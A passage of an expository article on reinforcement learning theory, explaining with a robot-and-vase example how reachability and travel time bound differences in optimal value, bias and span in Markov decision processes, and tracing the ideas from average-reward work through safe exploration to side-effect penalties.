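# How reachability bounds differences in optimal value between states of a Markov decision process

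## Markov decision processes, optimal value and reachability

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions in an environment whose responses may be partly random. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s and is now the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. The optimal value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect to collect from there if it acts as well as possible. Two states can differ greatly in optimal value, and the size of the difference normally depends on the rewards. But if the agent can get from one state to another, the first state's optimal value can be lower than the second's by only a limited amount. This limit depends on how quickly the agent can get there, and it holds for all rewards within a fixed range.

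Such limits interest researchers who want an artificial agent to finish its task without doing lasting damage. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) discuss a factory agent that breaks equipment. They consider this bad because it makes it harder to later pursue what the designers really wanted, which they may never have managed to write down.

### States, actions and policies

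An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that the agent moves to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. At each time step, the agent observes its state and picks an action. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, treats this as a restriction on the states, since a state has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If a vase broke an hour ago and the breakage still matters, the state has to record it.

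A small example has a robot, a vase and three states. The vase is intact in states I and J, where the robot is in room I and room J respectively, and broken in state B. The robot can move between I and J in one step. From I, it can also knock the vase over, which leads to B. It cannot leave B. The robot can also stay put in every state, and every move succeeds with certainty.

State B is a terminal state, meaning that every action taken in B leads straight back to B (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*). Many theorems about MDPs exclude such states. For example, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other one. The vase example deliberately violates that assumption, because nobody can unbreak the vase.

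A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which can depend on the whole history and can be randomized. A stationary deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms* proves that, with discounted rewards, some stationary deterministic policy does at least as well as every other policy from all starting states at once. Policies with memory are still useful in arguments. For example, "go to room J, and on arrival switch to a different plan" is a policy with memory, so by this theorem it cannot do better than the best stationary policy.

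### Rewards, discounting and optimal value

A reward function $R$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each state, and the agent collects $R(s)$ for each step it spends in $s$. Other definitions exist, such as the one in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which also allows the reward to depend on the action and the next state. Rewards on states are enough for the vase example.

The discount rate $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so a reward of 1 received $t$ steps from now counts as $\gamma^t$. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, interpret $\gamma$ as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as a trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. The survival interpretation is probably the easiest to picture. At every step the process ends with probability $1-\gamma$, and no reward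 follows. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) gives engine failure and a person shutting down a robot as possible reasons for the process to end. In the vase example $\gamma = 0.9$, so under this interpretation the robot has ten steps on average, counting the present one.

The optimal value of a state is the largest expected discounted sum of rewards that any policy $\pi$ obtains from it:

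$$V^*_R(s) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ \pi\right]$$

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli also call this quantity attainable utility. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the future into the present step and everything after it:

$$V^*_R(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*_R(s')$$

Discounting can change which action is optimal. An agent could instead maximize its long-run average reward per step, which is unaffected by the rewards in any finite initial period. Kaelbling and colleagues construct an environment with three possible first actions, whose values are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5 with a discount factor of 0.9. The second action is best under discounting, while the third has the best long-run average.

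With rewards between 0 and 1, optimal value has a ceiling. The best conceivable outcome is a reward of 1 at every step, worth $S = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ in total. Everything after the first term equals $\gamma S$, so $S = 1 + \gamma S$, and therefore

$$S = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The optimal value of a state is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. No reward is negative, so no value falls below 0. The optimal values of two states therefore differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, regardless of the rewards or the layout of the environment. A bound based on reachability is useful only if it is smaller than this.

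Restricting rewards to the range from 0 to 1 loses little generality. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every state, so the differences between values stay the same. Multiplying every reward by a positive factor multiplies the differences by that factor. To extend a bound on the differences from rewards between 0 and 1 to rewards between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, we therefore multiply it by $r_{\max} - r_{\min}$. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, rescale their results in the same way.

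Now let the reward be 1 in state J and 0 in the other two states.

- In J the robot can stay forever and collect 1 at every step, which reaches the ceiling: $V^*(J) = 1/(1-0.9) = 10$.
- In I the robot collects 0 for the present step and does best to move to J at once: $V^*(I) = 0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Waiting one step before moving would bring only $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, and breaking the vase would bring nothing.
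- In B the robot collects 0 forever: $V^*(B) = 0$.

Under this reward function, being in the wrong room costs the robot 1 and having broken the vase costs it 10.

These numbers depend on how often the goal gives a reward and on when rewards start to count. *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms* has a navigation example in which the goal gives a reward only once, so a state $d$ steps away has value $\gamma^d$. Room J gives a reward at every step, so a room $d$ steps from J has value $10\gamma^d$. The formula for $V^*_R(s)$ above counts the starting state's reward in full. Sutton and Barto start one step later, with the reward that follows the first action, and leave that reward undiscounted. If the robot earned its reward for the room it enters, under their timing it would collect 1 right away by moving from I to J, just as it would by staying in J, so both rooms would be worth 10.

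### What the dynamics determine

The states, actions and transition function make up the environment's dynamics, which determine which states the agent can reach, how likely it is to reach them and how long it takes. The reward function specifies what the agent should achieve, and Sutton and Barto advise designers not to use it to hint at how. In their example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them but lose the game.

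Some researchers remove the reward function from the model. Turner, Smith and colleagues call the result a rewardless MDP, and Richens and colleagues call it a controlled Markov process. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) studies a practical version of this separation, in which a learner first explores without seeing any rewards and must then produce a nearly optimal policy for whatever reward function it receives.

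For a given policy and starting state, the value is the sum over states of the expected number of discounted visits to each state times its reward, where discounting makes later visits count for less. A robot that starts in I, moves to J and stays there makes 1 discounted visit to I, 9 to J and none to B. The dynamics and the policy determine these counts, and the reward function only weights them. With a reward of 1 in J and 0 elsewhere, the value is 9.

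The dynamics alone determine an upper limit on the difference in optimal value between two states, namely the largest difference that any reward function could produce. They don't determine which state is better, since the broken vase is the worst state if only J has a reward and the best if only B does. They also don't guarantee any difference, since a constant reward function gives every state the same value. The reward in J already makes the value of J exceed that of B by 10, the largest difference possible. Between the two rooms it produces a difference of only 1, and it is not obvious from this one case whether another reward function would produce a larger difference.

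### Travel time

The travel time from $s$ to $s'$ under a policy is the number of steps until the agent first reaches $s'$. Jaksch and colleagues define it as a random variable because the trip may involve chance. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) uses the name "hitting time" and sets it to 0 if the agent is already there. The definition does not involve rewards. In the vase example nothing is random, and the shortest travel times are as follows.

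| From | to I | to J | to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| J | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | never | never | 0 |

In this table, "can reach" always means that some policy is certain to arrive within a fixed number of steps $k$. When transitions are random, a state may be reachable in a weaker sense.

Suppose the door between the rooms sticks and opens on each attempt with probability $1/D$. *Stochastic Shortest Path with Adversarially Changing Costs* (2020) contains a similar example, in which an action reaches the goal with probability $1/D$ and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The expected travel time $E$ satisfies $E = 1 + (1 - 1/D)E$, so $E = D$. The robot eventually gets through with probability 1, but no number of steps $k$ guarantees it. With $D = 10$, the probability that it is still stuck is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, after 10 attempts and about 0.5% after 50. A theorem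 that requires certain arrival within $k$ steps therefore does not apply, even though the average delay is modest.

When there are several routes, one can look for the policy with the smallest expected travel time. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) derives a recursion for it. Write $\tau(s)$ for the smallest expected travel time from $s$ to a target $s'$. For every state other than the target,

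$$\tau(s) = 1 + \min_a \sum_{x \neq s'} T(x \mid s, a)\, \tau(x)$$

This is again the Bellman equation, with a reward of −1 for each step outside the target and no discounting. Finding the shortest trip is therefore an optimal value problem with a reward function specific to one target.

Expected travel time is of little use when the agent might never arrive. Suppose the robot must carry the vase through the door and drops it half the time. The trip from I to J then takes one step with probability 1/2 and forever with probability 1/2, so its expected length is infinite. It is also infinite from B, where the robot has no chance of arriving, so expected travel time cannot distinguish an even chance from no chance. One alternative is the largest probability of ever arriving. *On the Structure and Computation of Random Walk Times in Finite Graphs* (2017) poses the reachability problem in roughly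 this way, as choosing a policy that maximizes the probability of reaching a desired set of states while staying out of an unsafe set. Richens and colleagues also measure their agents against the highest achievable probability of meeting a goal. But when the goal is only to arrive eventually, this probability does not account for delay. It is 1 whether the door opens once in ten attempts or once in a thousand.

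The policy most likely to reach a state eventually can also differ from the one most likely to reach it quickly. Suppose the robot can dash to J in one step with a 10% risk of breaking the vase, or creep there in five steps with no risk. Dashing gives it a better chance of having reached J after one step, but creeping gives it a better chance of reaching J in the end. Discounted reachability, a measure from later work on side effects, combines probability and delay in one number.

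An agent can always travel to another state first and then act optimally from there, whatever the reward function. If the trip is short and sure to succeed, the optimal value of the starting state therefore cannot be much lower than that of the destination.

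## 1960s to 2012: travel time limits value differences in average-reward problems

In the 1960s, operations researchers used this argument to study problems without discounting. Ross, in *Non-Discounted Denumerable Markovian Decision Models*, a Stanford technical report from the late 1960s, gives the example of a machine that deteriorates with time. At each inspection the owner either keeps the machine or replaces it, and wants the lowest average cost per period in the long run. For rewards instead of costs, the average-reward criterion ranks a policy $\pi$ by

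$$\lambda^\pi(s) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} R(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ \pi\right]$$

Discounted problems were easier because David Blackwell had proved that if costs are bounded and each state has finitely many actions, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal, even with infinitely many states. Ross therefore solved the discounted problem for discount factors approaching 1 and looked for an average-optimal policy in the limit. Howard Taylor had used this method, now called the vanishing discount approach, for replacement problems in 1965.

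### Why the differences have to stay bounded

Ross constructs a case where the method fails. An agent incurs a cost of 1 at every step. After $n$ steps it can opt for $n$ free steps, followed by a cost of 2 at every step forever. The average cost is 1 if the agent never opts and 2 if it opts at any time. But with $\gamma = 0.9$, opting after seven steps has a discounted cost of 9.79, against 10 for never opting, because discounting shrinks the costs that follow the free steps. Opting has the lower discounted cost whenever $\gamma^n$ is below 1/2, which is true for large enough $n$ whenever $\gamma$ is below 1. So the discount-optimal policy has an average cost of 2, however close $\gamma$ is to 1.

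The agent cannot get back from the higher-cost state, so its discounted cost there is $2/(1-\gamma)$. Its discounted cost from the start is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the difference grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

The vase example has the same feature. With a reward of 1 in J and 0 elsewhere, J is worth 1 more than I at every discount rate, but $1/(1-\gamma)$ more than B.

To see why this matters for the limit, fix a reference state $s_0$ and subtract $V^*_R(s_0)$ from the optimal values in the Bellman equation. With $h_\gamma(s) = V^*_R(s) - V^*_R(s_0)$, the equation becomes

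$$(1-\gamma)V^*_R(s_0) + h_\gamma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, h_\gamma(s')$$

The optimal values themselves may go to infinity, but the first term always lies between 0 and 1. If the differences $h_\gamma$ also stay within fixed limits, then all the terms converge along some sequence of discount rates approaching 1. The limit is an equation without discounting:

$$\lambda^* + h(s) = R(s) + \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s')$$

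Ross assumes that, for some constant $N$ and some sequence of discount rates approaching 1, the discounted costs of any two states differ by less than $N$. He proves that the limiting equation then has a bounded solution, and that choosing a minimizing action in each state gives the lowest possible average cost. He also proves that every limit of discount-optimal policies along the sequence is average-optimal.

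### Ross's condition on travel time

Checking this assumption directly would require the optimal values for a sequence of discount rates. Ross replaces it with a condition on travel time. The assumption holds if there is one state $j$ that the discount-optimal policies reach from every state in an expected time below $N$.

His proof is about costs, but it works in the same way for rewards between 0 and 1. Start in state $i$, follow the optimal policy, and let $\tau$ be the random time of arrival in $j$. The optimal value of $i$ splits at that moment:

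$$V^*_R(i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{discounted reward before arrival}\big] + \mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]\, V^*_R(j)$$

The reward before arrival is at most $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$, so $V^*_R(i)$ exceeds $V^*_R(j)$ by less than $N$. For the other direction, the reward before arrival is at least 0. This gives

$$V^*_R(j) - V^*_R(i) \le \big(1 - \mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]\big)\,V^*_R(j) \le \frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma} \le N$$

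The middle step uses the upper bound $1/(1-\gamma)$ on optimal value and Jensen's inequality, which gives $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau] \ge \gamma^{\mathbb{E}[\tau]}$. Every state's optimal value is therefore within $N$ of $j$'s, and the values of any two states differ by at most $2N$. If costs are between 0 and $M$, the bounds are $MN$ and $2MN$.

The second half of the proof is the familiar argument about travelling first and acting optimally afterwards, which would work with any travelling policy. The first half requires the optimal policy itself to pass through $j$, which is why travel towards a single state limits the differences in both directions here. The expression $(1-\gamma^N)/(1-\gamma)$ has the form of the discounted bound of 2020, but Ross needs only its limit as $\gamma \to 1$, which is $N$.

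The condition is easy to check in some models. If every action in every state leads to $j$ with probability at least 5%, the expected travel time to $j$ is at most 20 steps. An earlier condition from work by Cyrus Derman and Arthur Veinott required a uniform limit on travel time under every stationary deterministic policy, while Ross requires it only under the discount-optimal ones.

In the replacement problem, the owner can always replace a worn machine in one step at a cost of at most $M$, so a worn machine's discounted cost exceeds a new machine's by at most $M$. Ross proves that this one-way bound is enough for discount-optimal policies to come arbitrarily close to the best average cost, starting from a new machine. The bound doesn't guarantee that any stationary deterministic policy achieves the best average cost.

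In his counterexample, the states are 0, 1, 2, …. Staying in state $i$ costs $1/(i+1)$, while moving up one state or returning to 0 costs 1. A stationary deterministic policy must either stay in some state forever and incur its cost at every step, or keep moving at a cost of 1 per step. An agent that stays $i$ times in state $i$ before moving up has an average cost that falls to 0. The agent can return to state 0 from any state in one step, but the states with low staying costs are arbitrarily far from state 0, so the optimal discounted cost from state 0 can exceed that from a higher state by an arbitrarily large amount.

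Later work kept the requirement but met it in different ways. Hordijk (1975), in *Regenerative Markov decision models*, credits the technique to Taylor and Ross. He lets the limit grow with the starting state, which covers a queue of any length, and proves that under his conditions the differences in discounted value converge as the discount factor approaches 1.

In economics, Nishimura and Stachurski's *Stochastic Optimal Policies When the Discount Rate Vanishes* (2006) bounds differences in value without using a fixed target state. It compares two copies of an economy that start in different states and follow the same optimal policy, but with independent shocks. The initial difference in value is at most twice the largest reward times the expected time until the copy that started in the better state is in a state worth no more than the other's. Assumptions of this kind remain common. *On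 the Minimum Pair Approach for Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that results from the vanishing discount approach typically involve an upper bound on relative discounted values.

### Gain, bias and span

In the limiting equation, $\lambda^*$ is the optimal gain, the largest long-run average reward per step, and the solution $h^*$ is the optimal bias. *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy's bias as the expected total difference between the rewards it collects and its gain. The difference in bias between two states is thus the total advantage of starting in one rather than the other, after subtracting the long-run average. Adding a constant to $h^*$ gives another solution, so only differences between states matter. The span of $h^*$ is its largest entry minus its smallest.

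A single number $\lambda^*$ makes sense only if the best average is the same from every starting state. This is true in a communicating MDP, where for every pair of states some policy, possibly different for each pair, takes the agent from the first to the second. Hordijk (1974) extended this notion from Markov chains to decision processes. The best average is also the same from every starting state in the larger class of weakly communicating MDPs, which may have additional states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy.

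The vase example is in neither class. The robot can stay in room I forever, so it is not bound to leave, but it cannot return to I from B. With the reward in J, the best average reward is 1 from either room and 0 from B.

Suppose the robot has some glue. In B it can attempt a repair, which succeeds with probability 1/20 and puts the robot in room I with the vase intact. This makes the MDP communicating. With a reward of 1 in J and 0 elsewhere, the gain is 1 from every state, and the bias is 0 in J, −1 in I and −21 in B, so the span is 21. The bias in B is −21 because a repair takes 20 attempts on average, moving from I to J takes one more step, and each of these steps loses a reward of 1.

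### The diameter and the cost of learning

The longest expected trip in this MDP, even by the quickest route, is also the one from B to J, at 21 steps. This is the MDP's diameter $D$, a parameter that Jaksch and colleagues proposed in 2008:

$$D = \max_{s \neq s'}\, \min_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tau_{s \to s'}]$$

Here $\tau_{s \to s'}$ is the travel time from $s$ to $s'$. A finite MDP is communicating exactly when its diameter is finite. Jaksch and colleagues prove that an MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions has a diameter of at least $\log_A S - 3$, so the diameter can't be small in a large environment. With two actions and a million states, some pair of states is at least about 17 steps apart.

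They wanted to know how much reward an agent loses while it is still learning how its environment works. They measure the loss by regret, which is $n\lambda^*$ minus the reward that the agent has actually collected after $n$ steps. An agent that tries out unfamiliar actions may land in a bad part of the environment, and getting back to a good part may take it up to $D$ steps on average. For their algorithm UCRL2, the regret is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

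$$34\, D S \sqrt{A\, n \log(n/\delta)}$$

The diameter appears in this formula because of the travel argument. UCRL2 estimates the rewards and transition probabilities, then follows a nearly optimal policy for the most favourable MDP that is plausible given the data. If it overestimates the chance of reaching a good state instead of a bad one, the loss depends on how much better the good state is.

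Jaksch and colleagues show that the values the algorithm computes for any two states differ by at most $D$. Otherwise an agent in the worse state could improve on its optimal plan by first travelling to the better state, since the trip makes it miss an average of at most $D$ rewards, each at most 1.

They also prove that every learning algorithm has an expected regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAn}$ in some MDPs. Some dependence on the diameter is therefore unavoidable in the worst case, although this lower bound grows with $\sqrt{D}$ and the upper bound with $D$. Fruit and colleagues point out that in the MDP used to prove the lower bound, the diameter equals the span of the bias up to a constant factor, so the result doesn't show whether regret depends on the diameter or the span.

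### Bartlett and Tewari's theorem

The span seems more relevant, since a long trip back does little harm if the agent collects almost as much reward on the way. In *REGAL*, first published in 2009, Bartlett and Tewari (2012) obtain a regret bound of the same form with the span in place of $D$. One version of their algorithm requires an upper limit on the span in advance, and a version without this requirement has a bound that is worse by a factor of about $\sqrt{S}$.

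To compare their bound with the earlier one, they prove a theorem about travel time. In a weakly communicating MDP with rewards between 0 and 1, for any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ and any policy $\pi$,

$$h^*(s_2) - h^*(s_1) \le \lambda^*\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tau_{s_1 \to s_2}]$$

The proof starts with a finite number of steps. Let $V^n(s)$ be the largest expected total reward, without discounting, that the agent can collect in $n$ steps from $s$. An agent in $s_1$ can follow $\pi$ until it arrives in $s_2$, which takes $\tau$ steps, and then act optimally for the $n-\tau$ steps that remain. No reward is negative, so the trip itself cannot reduce the total. The optimal policy from $s_1$ does at least as well as this plan:

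$$V^n(s_1) \ge \mathbb{E}\big[V^{n-\tau}(s_2)\big]$$

It follows that

$$V^n(s_2) - V^n(s_1) \le \mathbb{E}\big[V^n(s_2) - V^{n-\tau}(s_2)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the value lost by arriving $\tau$ steps late with the same deadline. As $n$ grows, the left-hand side tends to $h^*(s_2) - h^*(s_1)$. The right-hand side tends to $\lambda^*\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]$, because an extra step before a distant deadline is worth $\lambda^*$.

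Bartlett and Tewari leave two details unstated. If the agent does not arrive before the deadline, the remaining reward counts as 0. They also exchange a limit and an expectation, which is valid when the expected travel time is finite because the reward lost always lies between 0 and $\tau$.

If the MDP is periodic, for instance because the agent is forced to alternate between two rooms, the differences $V^n(s_2) - V^n(s_1)$ may oscillate instead of converging. In that case, Bartlett and Tewari modify the MDP so that at each step the agent stays where it is with probability $1-\theta$ and otherwise moves as before, and they multiply all rewards by $\theta$. This leaves the bias unchanged and multiplies the gain by $\theta$ and expected travel times by $1/\theta$, so the product on the right-hand side stays the same.

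A shorter derivation from the limiting equation avoids these issues. In each state, the action that $\pi$ takes does no better than the maximum, so $h^*(s)$ is at least $R(s) - \lambda^*$ plus the expected bias of the next state. Applying this at every step until arrival, for a trip of finite expected length, gives

$$h^*(s_2) - h^*(s_1) \le \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \big(\lambda^* - R(s_t)\big)\right] \le \lambda^*\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tau]$$

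The first inequality is tighter than the theorem because it counts only the amount by which each step's reward falls short of the gain. In the vase example with glue, the robot gets no reward on its way from B to J, so each of the 21 steps falls short by the full $\lambda^* = 1$ and the theorem's bound is exact. If the reward in I and B were 0.9, each step would fall short by 0.1 and the difference in bias would be 2.1, but the theorem's bound would still be 21.

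### The one-way diameter

The span compares the best state with the worst, so only trips to the best state matter. Bartlett and Tewari write $\bar{s}$ for the state with the largest bias and define the one-way diameter as

$$D_{\text{ow}} = \max_s\, \min_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tau_{s \to \bar{s}}]$$

The gain is at most 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Applying the theorem to the trip from the worst state to $\bar{s}$ therefore gives their Corollary 5:

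$$\text{span}(h^*) \le D_{\text{ow}} \le D$$

Both inequalities can be arbitrarily loose, as they show with an example of two states. The agent earns $1-\alpha$ per step in state 1 and 1 per step in state 2. It can move from state 1 to state 2 with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and it never leaves state 2. The gain is 1. Setting $h^*(2) = 0$, the limiting equation for state 1 reads

$$1 + h^*(1) = (1-\alpha) + (1-\varepsilon)\,h^*(1)$$

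so $h^*(1) = -\alpha/\varepsilon$ and the span is $\alpha/\varepsilon$. The expected travel time from state 1 to state 2 is $1/\varepsilon$, which is the one-way diameter. The diameter is infinite, because the agent can't go back. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.02$, the three quantities are 2, 100 and infinity.

As printed, the example also has an action that keeps the agent in state 1 forever, so the MDP is not weakly communicating by the paper's definition. If both actions leave state 1 with probability $\varepsilon$, the MDP is weakly communicating and all the numbers stay the same.

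The span is $\alpha$ times the one-way diameter because each step spent waiting in state 1 loses only $\alpha$ in reward. This gap depends on the rewards and disappears when $\alpha = 1$, where state 1 earns nothing and the span equals $1/\varepsilon$. The one-way diameter is smaller than the diameter because $D$ includes the impossible trip from state 2 to state 1, which an agent with these rewards has no reason to make.

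Suppose instead, in the corrected version, that state 1 earns 1 and state 2 earns 0. State 1 is now the best state, and the agent cannot reach it from state 2, so the one-way diameter is infinite. The agent still leaves state 1 after $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average and earns nothing afterwards, so the gain is 0 and the span is $1/\varepsilon$. The one-way diameter is defined as a travel time, but it depends on the reward function because the rewards determine the destination.

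The regret bounds and Corollary 5 all concern one fixed reward function. Changing the reward function can change the gain, the bias and the best state, but not the expected travel time between two states under a given policy. Since the gain never exceeds 1 when rewards are between 0 and 1, this travel time limits the difference in bias for every such reward function. With glue, J can therefore never have an advantage of more than 21 over B. Without glue, the expected travel time from B to J is infinite, so it gives no limit.

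## 2012 to 2019: reachability as a measure of what an agent has changed

A learning agent that tries unfamiliar actions may do something it can't undo. The regret bound for UCRL2 doesn't help in that case, because it is finite only if the agent can get from every state to every other one. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, argue that few physical systems meet this condition. A robot helicopter learning to fly can't recover on its own after a crash, and most physical systems would break before an algorithm that favours rarely visited states had explored much. They therefore made the ability to return a requirement on the agent's behaviour instead of an assumption about its environment.

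### Keeping a way home

Their requirement refers to a home state $s_0$ and a recall. At each step, the experimenter recalls the agent with probability $1-\gamma$, and $T$ is the step at which this happens. An exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,P_{\pi_r}(\text{the agent reaches } s_0 \text{ from } s_T)\,\big] \ge \delta$$

The expectation covers the recall time, chance events during exploration and uncertainty about the transition probabilities themselves.

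In the vase example with home state I, a robot that only walks between the two rooms is 1-safe. If its first action breaks the vase, it can return home only if the recall comes before that action, which has probability 0.1 when $\gamma = 0.9$. But the definition only weakly restricts actions planned for after the recall is likely to have come, so a policy that waits 30 steps and then breaks the vase for certain is 0.96-safe.

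The same return policy has to work in all the environments the agent considers possible. Suppose a door behind the robot is either always open or always locked, with probability 1/2 each. If we averaged the transition probabilities, each attempt to open the door would succeed with probability 1/2, and a robot that kept trying would be sure to get home eventually. Its actual chance is 1/2. Moldovan and Abbeel use an example like this to show that average transition probabilities are not enough to judge safety. They also show that listing the safe states and actions is not enough, since an action may be safe to take once but not repeatedly.

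Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so it probably has no efficient algorithm. Moldovan and Abbeel instead compute a lower bound on the probability of return, using the average transition probabilities and subtracting a penalty wherever those probabilities are uncertain. They first find the return policy with the highest lower bound, then the most informative exploration policy that keeps the bound at $\delta$ or above.

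They tested this on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Without the safety requirement, it soon got stuck in a crater and reduced its uncertainty about the terrain (measured as entropy) by 3,214. With $\delta = 0.98$ the reduction was 7,680, and with $\delta = 0.70$ it was 35,975. The safety requirement helped the rover learn more, at least up to a point, because a stuck rover could not keep exploring.

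*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar idea to robots that learn by deep reinforcement learning, where exact planning is impossible. The agent learns two policies together, a forward policy for the task and a reset policy that returns the robot to its initial states. Before the robot takes an action chosen by the forward policy, the algorithm checks the reset policy's estimated value for that action. If the estimate is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over instead. When a successful reset earns 1 and everything else 0, this value is the probability that the reset will succeed. The requirement applies to each action, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's applies to a policy as a whole.

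A human still has to reset the environment when the reset policy fails several times in a row. In a small gridworld, where the agent moves between squares, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced these manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. In a simulated task of pushing a puck to a goal, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually earned the same reward. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) describes a safety layer that still uses this approach. It estimates the discounted probability of returning to the initial states and lets the task policy act only while this estimate stays above a threshold.

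Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state before it has visited that state or a similar one. They also treat all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

### Discounted reachability

A strict requirement to keep the starting state reachable also rules out useful work, such as making an omelette, because broken eggs can't be restored. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore replace the requirement with a penalty. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus $\beta\, d(c;b)$, where $c$ is its current state, $b$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far $c$ deviates from $b$, and $\beta$ is a weight that the designer chooses. With a suitable weight, the penalty outweighs the benefit of breaking a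 vase to save a few steps, but not the reward for making the omelette.

Their measures of deviation use discounted reachability, which in the notation used here is

$$\rho(x;y) = \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma^{\tau_{x \to y}}\big]$$

where $\tau_{x\to y}$ is the travel time from $x$ to $y$. If the agent never arrives, $\gamma^{\tau}$ counts as 0. Discounted reachability is the optimal value of $x$ when the agent earns 1 on its first arrival in $y$ and nothing else, so it satisfies a recursion of the same kind as the Bellman equation:

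$$\rho(y;y) = 1, \qquad \rho(x;y) = \gamma \max_a \sum_{z} T(z \mid x,a)\,\rho(z;y) \quad \text{for } x \neq y$$

When nothing is random, $\rho(x;y)$ is $\gamma$ to the power of the shortest travel time. In the vase example with $\gamma = 0.9$, it takes these values:

| From | to I | to J | to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| J | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Discounted reachability also accounts for what expected travel time and the probability of arrival each left out. For the robot that drops the vase at the door half the time, $\rho(\text{I};\text{J})$ is $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, while $\rho(\text{B};\text{J})$ is 0. For the sticking door that opens on one attempt in ten, the recursion is $\rho = 0.9\,(0.1 + 0.9\rho)$, so $\rho \approx 0.47$. A door that opened on one attempt in a thousand would give about 0.009. A trip that always took ten steps would have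 the same expected length as the sticking door's, but would give only $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. The sticking door's value is higher because early arrivals raise the average of $\gamma^\tau$ more than late ones lower it.

The discount rate determines how much delay is worth accepting for a better chance of success. Dashing to J in one step with a 10% risk of breaking the vase gives $0.9\gamma$, and creeping there safely in five steps gives $\gamma^5$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, dashing is better, by 0.81 to 0.59, but with $\gamma = 0.99$, creeping is better, by 0.95 to 0.89.

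As $\gamma$ approaches 1, delay stops mattering altogether. Krakovna and colleagues prove that discounted reachability then approaches the largest probability of ever arriving:

$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} \rho(x;y) = \max_\pi P_\pi(\tau_{x\to y} < \infty)$$

Since $\gamma^\tau$ is at most 1 if the agent arrives and 0 if it doesn't, no policy's expected $\gamma^\tau$ exceeds its probability of arriving. So $\rho(x;y)$ never exceeds the right-hand side, which is the maximum probability of arriving. For a policy that attains this maximum, the expected $\gamma^\tau$ rises to it as $\gamma \to 1$. Since $\rho(x;y)$ is at least as large as this expectation, it has the same limit.

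### Unreachability and relative reachability

The simplest way to measure deviation is to ask how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define unreachability as

$$d_{\text{UR}}(c;b) = 1 - \rho(c;b)$$

With room I as the baseline, moving to J gives $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ and breaking the vase gives $1 - 0 = 1$. Without discounting, moving to J would give 0, because the robot can undo it.

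A penalty of 1 is also the maximum. If the room contained a hundred vases, breaking one would make the original state unreachable, so breaking the other 99 or setting fire to the house would add nothing to the penalty. The penalty would therefore give an agent whose task involves one irreversible step no incentive to avoid further damage.

Relative reachability takes all states into account. For each state $s$, it records how much less reachable $s$ is from the current state than from the baseline, counts any increase as 0, and averages the results:

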